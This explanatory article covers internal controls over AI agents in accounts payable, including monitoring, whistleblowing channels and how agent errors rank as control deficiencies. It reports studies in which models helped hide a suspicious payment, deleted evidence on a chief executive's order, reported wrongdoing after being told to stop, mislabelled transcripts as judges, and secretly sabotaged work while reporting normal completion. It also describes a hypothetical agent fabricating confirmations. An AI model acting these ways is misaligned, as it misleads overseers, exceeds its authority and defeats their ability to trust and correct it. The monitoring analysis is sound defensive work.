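Staff elsewhere in the company still have useful information, but they no longer talk to a payables clerk. The company could send each department head a short monthly list of the largest payments charged to their budget, with the quantities billed. A warehouse supervisor who saw 48 cartons billed when she had counted 46 could then report the discrepancy.

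She would also need to know where to report it. ACFE found that 32% of whistleblowers who reported to a person instead of a formal channel went first to their direct supervisor. In payables, that supervisor may own the agent and earn a bonus on the invoices it clears. The hotline form should therefore let people report a system as well as a person, and reports about the agent should go to internal audit. COSO interprets principle 14 to mean that everyone involved in an AI process should understand the limits on its use and how to raise concerns.

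AI can also discourage people from reporting wrongdoing if it reads their messages. ACFE found that 34% of people who reported through a formal channel used email, and some companies now use software to read staff messages. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Whistleblowing and the machine*, observe that digital environments make it harder to act anonymously. A company whose agents read staff email should not give those agents access to its hotline.

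### Do agents report wrongdoing or help hide it?

An agent that does a clerk's work sees what the clerk would have seen. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put 13 models in the position of an assistant on a startup founder's laptop. The founder is closing the company and wants to tell investors that $180,000 is left to distribute. The files show that he has paid himself a $35,000 "consulting fee" and that the company's lawyer told him to wait for her approval before sending any figure. He then asks the agent to clean up the records.

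In 119 of 260 runs (46%), the models altered records in ways that could hide the evidence. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 of its runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In one run, GPT-5.5 replaced the line showing the transfer with one for a generic reserve. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board minutes so that the board seemed to have approved the fee.

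Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and developed this one largely on two models, so the rates don't rank models reliably. They also used an AI judge to score the runs. Still, the result shows that many capable models will help a user hide a suspicious payment if each request looks like routine tidying.

The wrongdoing is much more obvious in *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026). An agent at a fictional company monitors staff messages and has instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. An employee writes that he has found fraud and intends to tell federal authorities, and later that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the agent that the employee has been "taken care of" and orders it to delete his messages.

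In January 2026, Rivasseau ran 160 tests on 16 models, some of them already old, and gave the agents no direct way to contact the police. The agent deleted messages in 105 runs, refused without alerting anyone in 39, and tried to get help in the other 16. GPT-5.2 tried to get help in all ten of its runs, and three other models never deleted anything.

Neither experiment put people in the same position, and some employees do help their bosses hide fraud. But a chief executive who wants records deleted has to find a willing employee, and each person asked might become a witness. Executives also cause the largest fraud losses, with a median of $475,000 in ACFE's study, compared with $50,000 for ordinary employees. CAQ's *Audit Committee Insights* (2026) suggests that directors ask how management identifies where AI may be increasing the risk of override or reducing accountability. They could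 start by asking which agents can delete records and who can order them to.

### Should an agent report on its own initiative?

Some agents go further than refusing and report suspected wrongdoing without permission. In another run of the laptop scenario, GPT-5.5 sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, and passed details from the founder's files to the lawyer. It later warned investors not to rely on the notice, even though the founder had told it to stop acting. Its suspicion was correct, so this is the most favorable case for such reporting.

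Agents also report things that aren't wrong. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study of 14 models in which some tried to blow the whistle even when the supposed misconduct was explicitly harmless. Whether the models disclosed anything depended heavily on how much autonomy they had and how involved the organization's leaders were in it.

False alarms would be a serious problem at the scale of a payables department. Suppose two of the 10,000 monthly invoices are fraudulent, and the agent reports 90% of fraudulent invoices and 1% of honest ones. It would file about 102 reports a month, about 100 of them false. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 10 of every 12 reports would be false. A clerk who makes an accusation risks friendships and perhaps a job, and so tends to wait for good evidence. An agent doesn't have this fear, which stops some true reports as well as weak ones.

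An agent also lacks clear authority to send a company's information to outsiders. Lynch and colleagues quote the then-current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which barred models from enforcing law or morality and gave whistleblowing as an example. They read both the Model Spec and Claude's constitution as favoring refusal over unauthorized action. A user who is refused can still find a more compliant agent, but harm from a mistaken refusal is usually easier to undo than harm from a mistaken accusation.

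Slavkovik and colleagues think agents should be able to blow the whistle, but only under rules. In their design, an agent may report only through authorized channels, starting with internal compliance. If that fails or the matter is urgent, the report can go to an independent auditor or a regulator. Someone screens each report to check that the agent had legitimate access to the information and that reliable records don't contradict the claim. Investigators can look up who made a report, but others see only a pseudonym. Slavkovik and colleagues haven't tested the design, and they concede that it is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing.

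A company can resolve most of the doubt about an AI agent's authority to report wrongdoing by treating the reports as auditing. If the company instructs the agent to tell internal audit about any request to delete, misdate or relabel a record, the agent is doing assigned work when it reports one. Twelve reports a month would take an internal auditor perhaps a day, and any false accusations would stay inside the company.

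A manager who can edit the agent's instructions could remove its duty to report improper requests, so nobody in payables should have sole control over that duty. The company shouldn't rely on the agent's willingness to report either. A separate program can log every instruction to the agent and flag those that concern posted entries. Internal audit can also occasionally send the agent an improper request and check whether a report arrives.

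The law is unsettled on whether whistleblower protections cover people who delegate their reporting to an AI agent. Slavkovik and colleagues raise this question about the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive. In the US, section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers an employee who causes information "to be provided", which may include someone who sets up an agent to report. But the employee must reasonably believe that the conduct is illegal, which would be difficult to show if the employee never read the report.

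### What to measure

Since few colleagues will notice the agent's mistakes, the company has to look for them deliberately. For automated processing, COSO suggests tracking how long exceptions wait and how often staff reverse or override the AI's work. Uniqus Consultech adds errors found by independent sampling, unauthorized actions, and checks that no invoices are missing. The invented company might choose these thresholds:

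| Indicator | Usual | Investigate | Act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in a random 100 paid invoices a month | 0 to 3 over 12 months | 2 in one month, or 4 to 8 over 12 months | 9 or more over 12 months: clerks check invoices before payment |
| Postings that staff later reverse | 10 to 30 a month | Fewer than 10 or more than 30 | More than 67: suspend automatic posting |
| Mismatched invoices held | 200 to 400 a month | Fewer than 200 or more than 400 | More than 600: add a reviewer |
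| Held invoices older than five working days | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 30 | More than 30, or any that could leave a cost out of the month |
| False invoices, out of 10 planted a month, that the reviewer approves | 0 | 1 | 2 or more: someone else rechecks the month's approvals |
| Attempts at a forbidden action, such as changing bank details | 0 | – | 1: suspend the agent and tell internal audit |

The error limits follow from materiality. Nine errors in a year's sample of 1,200 is a rate of 0.75%, just above the 0.67% at which errors could add up to $4 million. If the true rate were an acceptable 0.3%, a single month's sample would contain two or more errors only about 4% of the time, so two errors in a month are worth investigating.

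Some indicators have a lower limit too, because a month with almost no reversals may mean either that the agent did well or that nobody checked its work. The planted invoices test the person who reviews held invoices. They should come from a test supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, in case one gets paid.

Uniqus also recommends breaking the results down by model, prompt and data version, and comparing period-end with ordinary days. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in a month, an acceptable rate. If 18 of them fall in the last three days, the agent has a problem with deadlines that the monthly figure doesn't show.

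### Why a low exception rate proves little

Suppose the agent keeps its original authority to clear mismatches, and it holds 300 invoices in January and 100 in June. A dashboard would show the exception rate improving from 3% to 1%. Suppliers may have become more careful, or the agent may have begun accepting explanations more readily. If it cleared 200 mismatches in June and was wrong on about half of them, losing $200 each time, the company lost about $20,000 that month even though the exception rate improved.

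The exception rate counts only what the agent chose to hold. If a rule-based program counts mismatches independently and still finds 300, suppliers haven't changed.

Sampling approved invoices shows whether the agent was right, but the choice of sample matters. A random sample of 100 of the month's invoices would often contain none of the 100 wrong clearances. A clerk who checks 20 of the 200 cleared mismatches, half of which are wrong, will almost certainly find the problem. The company needs both samples, because the random one can reveal kinds of errors that nobody thought to look for.

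### Separate evaluations of an agent

COSO suggests periodic tests on historical and hypothetical data, independent challenge sessions and simulated attacks, because ongoing monitoring can miss a slow loss of accuracy. Uniqus wants internal audit to evaluate how the company approves, changes and retires agents instead of redoing the agents' work. For example, internal audit could check whether the company investigated every threshold breach in the last quarter.

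A model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, so separate evaluations should rely mainly on the agent's live work, with test invoices hidden among ordinary ones.

ACFE links surprise audits to a 50% lower median fraud loss, although fewer than half of the organizations in its data held them. Part of that benefit probably comes from clerks taking more care because an audit could happen at any time. An agent won't do that, but a surprise audit also gives the people who configure the agent less time to change its settings before the auditors see them.

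### AI that monitors AI

People can't read the logs of 10,000 invoices a month, but another model can. COSO lists this as an advantage of generative AI and adds that monitoring systems also need monitoring. In one of its examples, an AI system that checked a supplier file for duplicate records missed them when new suppliers were entered in a local currency format, until its owner had the format standardized.

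A monitor can be judged by its precision, the share of its alerts that are correct, and its recall, the share of real problems it catches. If a monitor flags 50 payments and 20 are bad, its precision is 40%. If there were 25 bad payments in all, its recall is 80%. Precision is easy to measure because someone follows up on the alerts. To estimate recall, the company has to sample payments the monitor did not flag. In a COSO example, a company retrains its expense monitor if either measure falls below a set level. The new version goes live only after people have compared it with the old one.

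A monitor may share blind spots with the agent it watches, especially if both run on the same model. Anthropic's testing tool Petri has this weakness. Petri uses one model to set up simulated situations for the model under test and another to score what happens. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, but SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the scoring models are often based on the models under test and may inherit their biases.

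A monitor can also misreport what it has correctly understood. Lynch and colleagues had AI judges read 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The judges labeled whether the model had complied, and the correct answer was always no. When the prompt explained that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt instead attached that consequence to the "compliant" label, it was wrong in 16.7%. Some judges reasoned openly that the correct label would do harm.

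Judges from other developers were wrong in 1% to 14% of cases in the first condition. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the transcripts concerned refusals that Claude models tend to approve of. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because the model then declined to give a label. Deciding whether a payment is a duplicate raises no such moral question, but the prospect of an alert leaving a small supplier unpaid might still sway a monitor's answer. The company should ask the monitor for a finding, not tell it what will happen next, and let it answer "unsure".

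A monitor needs accurate information as much as good judgment. In another of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, ten never secretly sabotaged the experiment and one did so once. In one of the Gemini runs, the agent replaced a key file with zeros and posted a summary that reported normal completion. It admitted the change only after the project lead asked whether the summary had left anything out.

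A monitor that read only that summary would have found nothing wrong. The payables monitor should therefore read the bank's records, the mail server's logs and the supplier file's change history, none of which the agent can edit. The model can look for patterns that no fixed rule describes. A person should investigate its alerts and check a sample of the payments it passed.

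## When an agent's errors become a deficiency or a material weakness

Monitoring an agent will turn up problems, and someone has to decide how serious each one is. Principle 17 of the COSO framework calls on organizations to evaluate deficiencies in internal control and report them promptly to the people who can correct them, including senior management and the board where appropriate.

For financial reporting, the PCAOB defines three levels of severity in AS 2201.

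| Level | What it means | Whom the auditor must tell in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Control deficiency | The design or operation of a control doesn't let management or employees prevent or detect misstatements in time | Management |
| Significant deficiency | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough for the attention of those who oversee financial reporting | The audit committee as well |
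| Material weakness | A reasonable possibility that controls will not prevent or detect in time a material misstatement of the annual or interim statements | Management and the audit committee, and then investors, through an adverse opinion |

How severe a deficiency is depends on how likely the company's controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. The threshold for likelihood is only a "reasonable possibility", which means anything more likely than remote, and the auditor doesn't have to put a percentage on it. To judge size, the auditor considers the total value of transactions exposed to the flaw, including the volume expected in future periods.

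A company can therefore have a material weakness even if its accounts contain no errors. CFO Dive reports that in February 2026 the technology company Kyndryl disclosed material weaknesses after reviewing its cash management practices, but made no restatements. An auditor also may not conclude that a control works just because the accounts are correct.

### Where an agent fits in the definition

When an agent performs a control, it makes more sense to treat the agent as part of the control and ask whether the whole arrangement catches misstatements in time than to read the PCAOB's definition of a deficiency literally. The definition refers to "management or employees, in the normal course of performing their assigned functions". An agent is neither, so on a literal reading any control it performs alone would be deficient, because no employee is in a position to catch the misstatement. A program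 that blocks payments above $25,000 would be deficient for the same reason, yet the PCAOB accepts automated controls.

A control is deficient in operation if it doesn't work as designed, or if the person performing it lacks the necessary authority or competence. An invoice review by an untrained clerk is therefore deficient even before the clerk makes a mistake. This wording doesn't cover an agent that failed its qualification tests but hasn't yet made an error on a live invoice, because no person performs the agent's work. An auditor could still find a deficiency by concluding that a control that relies on an unsuitable agent is badly designed.

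A perfectly accurate agent can still be part of a deficiency. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer lists absent or inadequate segregation of duties as an example of a deficiency. Letting one agent propose, approve, record and pay an invoice fits that description, even if the agent has never paid a wrong one.

### Model errors, deviations and misstatements

People tend to call three different events "errors". A model error is a wrong output from the model. A deviation occurs when a control does not operate as designed. A misstatement is a wrong figure or a missing item in the financial statements. Any of them can occur without the others.

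| What happens at the invented company | Model error | Deviation | Misstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading agent misreads $4,800 as $4,300, and the rule-based program holds the invoice | Yes | No | No |
| Someone switches the matching program off for an afternoon, but every invoice happens to be right | No | Yes | No |
| The agent posts a repair bill as new equipment, and the company has no check on account coding | Yes | No | Yes, until someone corrects it |
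| The manager approves a held invoice without reading it, and two of the cartons never arrived | No | Yes | Yes, by $200 |

The program caught the misread invoice, and 50 such catches a month would be evidence that the control works. No control covered the repair bill, so there was no deviation, but the missing check is itself a deficiency in design.

If the company instead relies on the agent to perform the match, the agent is the control, so each wrong match is also a deviation. Splitting the work between an agent and fixed rules, as the invented company can do, keeps most of the model's mistakes from being deviations.

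Catching an agent's error counts in the company's favor only if a control caught it. A program that stops a duplicate invoice is a working control, but if the supplier phones to say that it was paid twice, the company found the error by luck. KPMG advises companies that find a problem in an AI system's design or output to improve the system and also consider whether the problem indicates a control deficiency. A team that only rewrites the prompt after the supplier's call has fixed the agent without considering whether its controls are deficient.

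### A worked classification

Suppose the agent has its original authority and gets 0.5% of invoices wrong. That is 50 invoices a month worth $250,000, or $3 million a year, which is below the $4 million materiality threshold.

Suppose the vendor updates the model in the spring, the error rate triples to 1.5%, and nobody notices for three months. In each of those months, the agent makes errors on 150 invoices worth $750,000.

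- Nine ordinary months at $250,000 come to $2.25 million.
- Three bad months at $750,000 come to another $2.25 million.
- The year's total is $4.5 million, which is material.

If no other control would catch these errors, the company has a material weakness. The update only exposed an existing flaw. Before the spring, the company already had no way to notice a jump in the error rate, and a jump lasting all year would have cost $9 million. Each month at the higher rate adds $500,000 to the $3 million, so two unnoticed months are enough to reach the threshold.

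The monitoring described earlier might not detect the change that quickly. Two errors in a monthly sample of 100 trigger an investigation, but at a 1.5% error rate only about 44% of samples would contain two or more. The weekly rerun of 300 stored invoices would probably also miss a change this small.

The auditor also has to consider compensating controls, meaning other controls that might catch what this one misses. They count only if they are precise enough to catch a misstatement that could be material. Suppose 40 department heads compare spending with their budgets each month and question differences above $100,000. If $750,000 of errors were spread evenly across the departments, each would have less than $19,000, and nobody would question it.

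A better compensating control would have clerks compare the company's postings with suppliers' monthly statements before the books close. If tests with planted errors show that the clerks find 80% of the errors by value, only $0.9 million of the $4.5 million would stay in the accounts. Even a full year of errors at the tripled rate would leave $1.8 million uncorrected.

| Situation | Left in the accounts | Possible total if the rate tripled | Likely level |
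|---|---|---|---|
| Rate stays at 0.5%, and the company would notice and reverse a rise within a month | $3.0 million | $3.5 million | Significant deficiency |
| Rate stays at 0.5%, and nobody would notice a rise | $3.0 million | $9.0 million | Material weakness |
| Rate triples for three months, and nobody notices | $4.5 million | $9.0 million | Material weakness |
| Rate triples for three months, but clerks check suppliers' statements | $0.9 million | $1.8 million | Deficiency, probably significant |

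Even with the statement check in place, the company lacks a control over model changes. The audit committee would probably want to know, since other agents may have the same problem.

These figures rest on several simplifying assumptions:

- Every wrong invoice is wrong by its full $5,000. If the typical error were the $200 for two missing cartons, 900 errors would come to only $180,000.
- All the errors run in the same direction. If each of the 900 were equally likely to overstate or understate costs, they would mostly cancel out, leaving a net error of around $150,000.
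- The statement check works equally well on all errors. In fact it would miss an invoice posted to the wrong account, or one on which the supplier's own claim is false.

The assumption that errors all run in the same direction is more realistic for an agent than for a group of clerks, because clerks make different mistakes, while an agent that trusts suppliers' explanations too readily will overpay nearly every time.

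The hardest judgment is whether a tripled rate is a reasonable possibility. Management could argue that most updates improve a model, which the example does not disprove, but it would need evidence, such as how much the error rate moved in earlier qualification tests. Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* recounts a 2018 warning that the SEC's accounting staff may object to a conclusion about material weakness if management did not fully evaluate all potential misstatements.

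Timing can also change the result, because management and the auditor judge controls as of the last day of the fiscal year. If the company adds the statement check in July, the weakness may be gone by December 31, but a check added in November may not have run long enough for the auditor to test. The definition of a material weakness also covers quarterly statements, so $2.25 million of errors might be material to one quarter's statements even if the year's total were not material to the annual statements.

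### Errors with a common cause

Several small deficiencies can add up to a material weakness. The PCAOB tells auditors to evaluate together any deficiencies that affect the same significant account or disclosure, the same assertion about it (such as whether it is complete), or the same component of internal control.

Suppose the company uses one model in three agents that handle supplier invoices, month-end accruals and employees' expense claims. A bad update could cause misstatements of $1.5 million, $1.6 million and $1.2 million. Each team would report a problem well below $4 million, but the three add up to $4.3 million.

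The common cause affects likelihood as well as size. If each failure had a 10% chance of happening in a given year and the three were unrelated, all three would happen in about one year in 1,000. If a single update triggers all of them, the chance of all three in a given year could be as high as 10%, which would be hard to call remote.

The PCAOB's grounds for combining deficiencies don't include a shared cause, but the existing grounds are enough here because all three sets of errors affect expenses and the missing control over model changes belongs to one component. The practical difficulty is that the teams may never compare their errors. A log that records the model version behind every error would show that the three problems began on the same day.

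### When the agent deceived its reviewers

The PCAOB lists four indicators of a material weakness: fraud of any size by senior management, a restatement to correct a material misstatement, a material misstatement that the auditor found and the company's controls would have missed, and ineffective oversight by the audit committee.

Suppose the agent wrote "late delivery confirmed by warehouse" on 40 mismatched invoices, although the warehouse never replied. The accounts-payable manager read the notes and let the payments stand. At $200 per invoice, the loss is $8,000.

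The indicator for fraud by senior management does not apply, because a payables agent is closer to a clerk than to a senior manager. Under the PCAOB's definition, senior management includes the executives who certify the company's reports and other senior managers with a significant role in financial reporting. If the chief financial officer had told the agent to write the notes, the indicator would apply despite the small amount, because the fraud would be the officer's.

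The amount is ignored because a chief financial officer who lies about $8,000 could have overridden any control in the company, which puts every control in doubt. That reasoning is still relevant to a deceptive agent, but the damage depends on how many controls rely on what the agent writes. If its notes support only the 3,600 mismatches it clears in a year, the exposure is about $720,000. If it also explains the differences in the monthly reconciliation, the controller can no longer trust the support for an accounts-payable balance of about $32 million.

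Who discovered the false notes also matters. If internal audit found them by comparing them with the mail server's log, a control worked, though perhaps late. If the external auditor found them and the resulting misstatement was material, the discovery would itself indicate a material weakness. An audit committee that knew about the false notes and asked no questions might also indicate one.

The PCAOB adds a more general test, based on what would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs" that the company is recording transactions properly. A prudent official who learned that an agent had fabricated 40 confirmations would want to know how many more it had fabricated. Until the company can answer, it will struggle to defend a low severity rating.

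### Should tolerance ranges redefine failure?

There is a good case for COSO's idea of defining control failure by tolerance ranges instead of pass or fail. The PCAOB already accepts occasional deviations. If every wrong answer counted as a failure, an agent that is wrong on 0.1% of invoices would look no better than one that is wrong on 2%. A measured error rate also lets the company estimate its exposure, which it could rarely do with its clerks.

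A company that sets a tolerance for an agent's errors may stop investigating the ones within it. A supervisor who found an invoice that a clerk had posted wrongly would ask how it happened. Under a tolerance of 50 errors a month, the company might not ask until the fifty-first, although one of the first 50 could be the start of a new kind of fraud. An error rate also doesn't show how much money is at stake. A rate of 0.3% means 360 wrong invoices a year, and if each was for about $24,000, they would total $8.6 million.

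Whatever range a company chooses, the PCAOB's definitions still apply. Management could define the agent's control as one that gets 99.5% of invoices right, and the agent would then operate as designed while making 50 errors a month. But under AS 2201, a control that operates as designed still has a design deficiency if it would not meet its objective. A wide tolerance therefore changes the deficiency from one of operation to one of design without reducing the possible misstatement.

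The SEC's staff ask about small errors too. PLI's *An SEC Comment on a Control Deficiency* reproduces a letter to a company that had corrected immaterial errors in how it presented its operations in Turkey. The staff asked who found the errors, when and how, whether a control deficiency caused them, and how the company had rated that deficiency. The company could not have answered these questions by saying that the errors fell within tolerance.

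Tolerances are more useful for deciding when to investigate or suspend an agent than for deciding whether a deficiency exists. The company should still correct and explain every error it finds. FEI's framework includes a process for managing and resolving outliers, which could serve this purpose. Tolerances should also be set in dollars, and well below $4 million because errors can also arise outside payables.

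### Finding the cause and telling the right people

COSO wants companies to evaluate AI deficiencies for severity, root cause and scope, as they would in any other process. It adds causes that a payables department would not have looked for when clerks made the errors, such as poor prompt design, faulty document retrieval, and model changes that bypass change control. It also recommends a playbook that matches common failures with corrective actions agreed in advance.

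Misidentifying the cause can make matters worse. If the vendor's update made the agent misread freight charges, adding a line to the prompt may hide that symptom while other errors from the same update continue.

The accounts-payable manager, who owns the agent, should report its errors but not rate their severity, because a material weakness would reflect badly on the manager. The controller could propose a rating and internal audit could challenge it.

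Someone also has to decide in advance which findings go to the audit committee, and Nvidia's case shows what can happen otherwise. On December 4, 2026, the company said it had material weaknesses in its control environment (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). Senior managers had failed to report relationships as company policy required. The outcomes of earlier internal reports about a former executive officer had not reached the appropriate people, and the policy did not specify when such matters had to be escalated.

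Nvidia said these failures "could result in" a material misstatement. According to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, the company also said that PwC's earlier audit of its controls no longer holds.

Nvidia's weaknesses concern executives rather than software, but a company could make the same mistake with reports about an agent. To avoid this, the hypothetical company might require that any fabricated record be reported to internal audit within a day, and that any unapproved model change that affected payments be reported to the audit committee.

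### What companies have disclosed

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have publicly blamed a material weakness on AI. Such a disclosure could have gone unnoticed, because companies describe their weaknesses in their own words and have no standard label for AI.

KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) examined 3,307 annual reports for fiscal years ending by June 30, 2025, and found material weaknesses at 238 of the companies (7%). The report has no category for AI failures, and most of the period it covers was before companies gave agents much authority. AI appears in it only as a strain on staff, such as accounting teams that were upgrading their systems to support AI.

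The nearest precedent is a weakness in IT controls. Among companies with material weaknesses, the share reporting problems with IT, software, security or access rose from 31% in 2021 to 58% in 2025. KPMG attributes the rise partly to the growing number of systems that matter for financial reporting. In January 2026, the financial data company FactSet reported that a material weakness remained in some of its IT processes, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Financial Software Firm FactSet to Tackle Accounting Weakness* (2026).

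In one filing that KPMG quotes, a company reported a material weakness in automated controls, and the IT general controls behind them, for tools that take in and transform data from third-party processors. It concluded that other automated controls, and manual controls that relied on the affected information, were also ineffective. The payables agent does similar work when it turns suppliers' PDFs into data, so a flaw in the controls over it could make the match, the payment limit and the manager's review ineffective too.

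The absence of disclosed cases is weak evidence about how often AI gets financial reporting wrong. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that one in four executives admitted that AI errors in financial reporting had reached external audiences. Many of those errors may have been trivial, but any that reached published financial statements got past every control, which suggests at least a control deficiency.

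Companies' filings are a poor place to look for AI failures in general. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 publicly reported AI incidents to 21 listed US companies and read the companies' filings for the following 12 months. The companies identified only four of the incidents in their filings and mentioned the legal consequences of three more. They tended to disclose incidents with large financial effects or formal legal proceedings, such as a $304 million impact at Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise.

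Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their figures don't show that companies broke any disclosure rule or that the other incidents were material. Their source also relies on press coverage, so it would rarely include an agent that posted invoices wrongly.

If the invented company had to disclose its material weakness, it could truthfully report ineffective controls over changes to a third-party application used in accounts payable. Investors reading this would not learn that the application was an AI agent.
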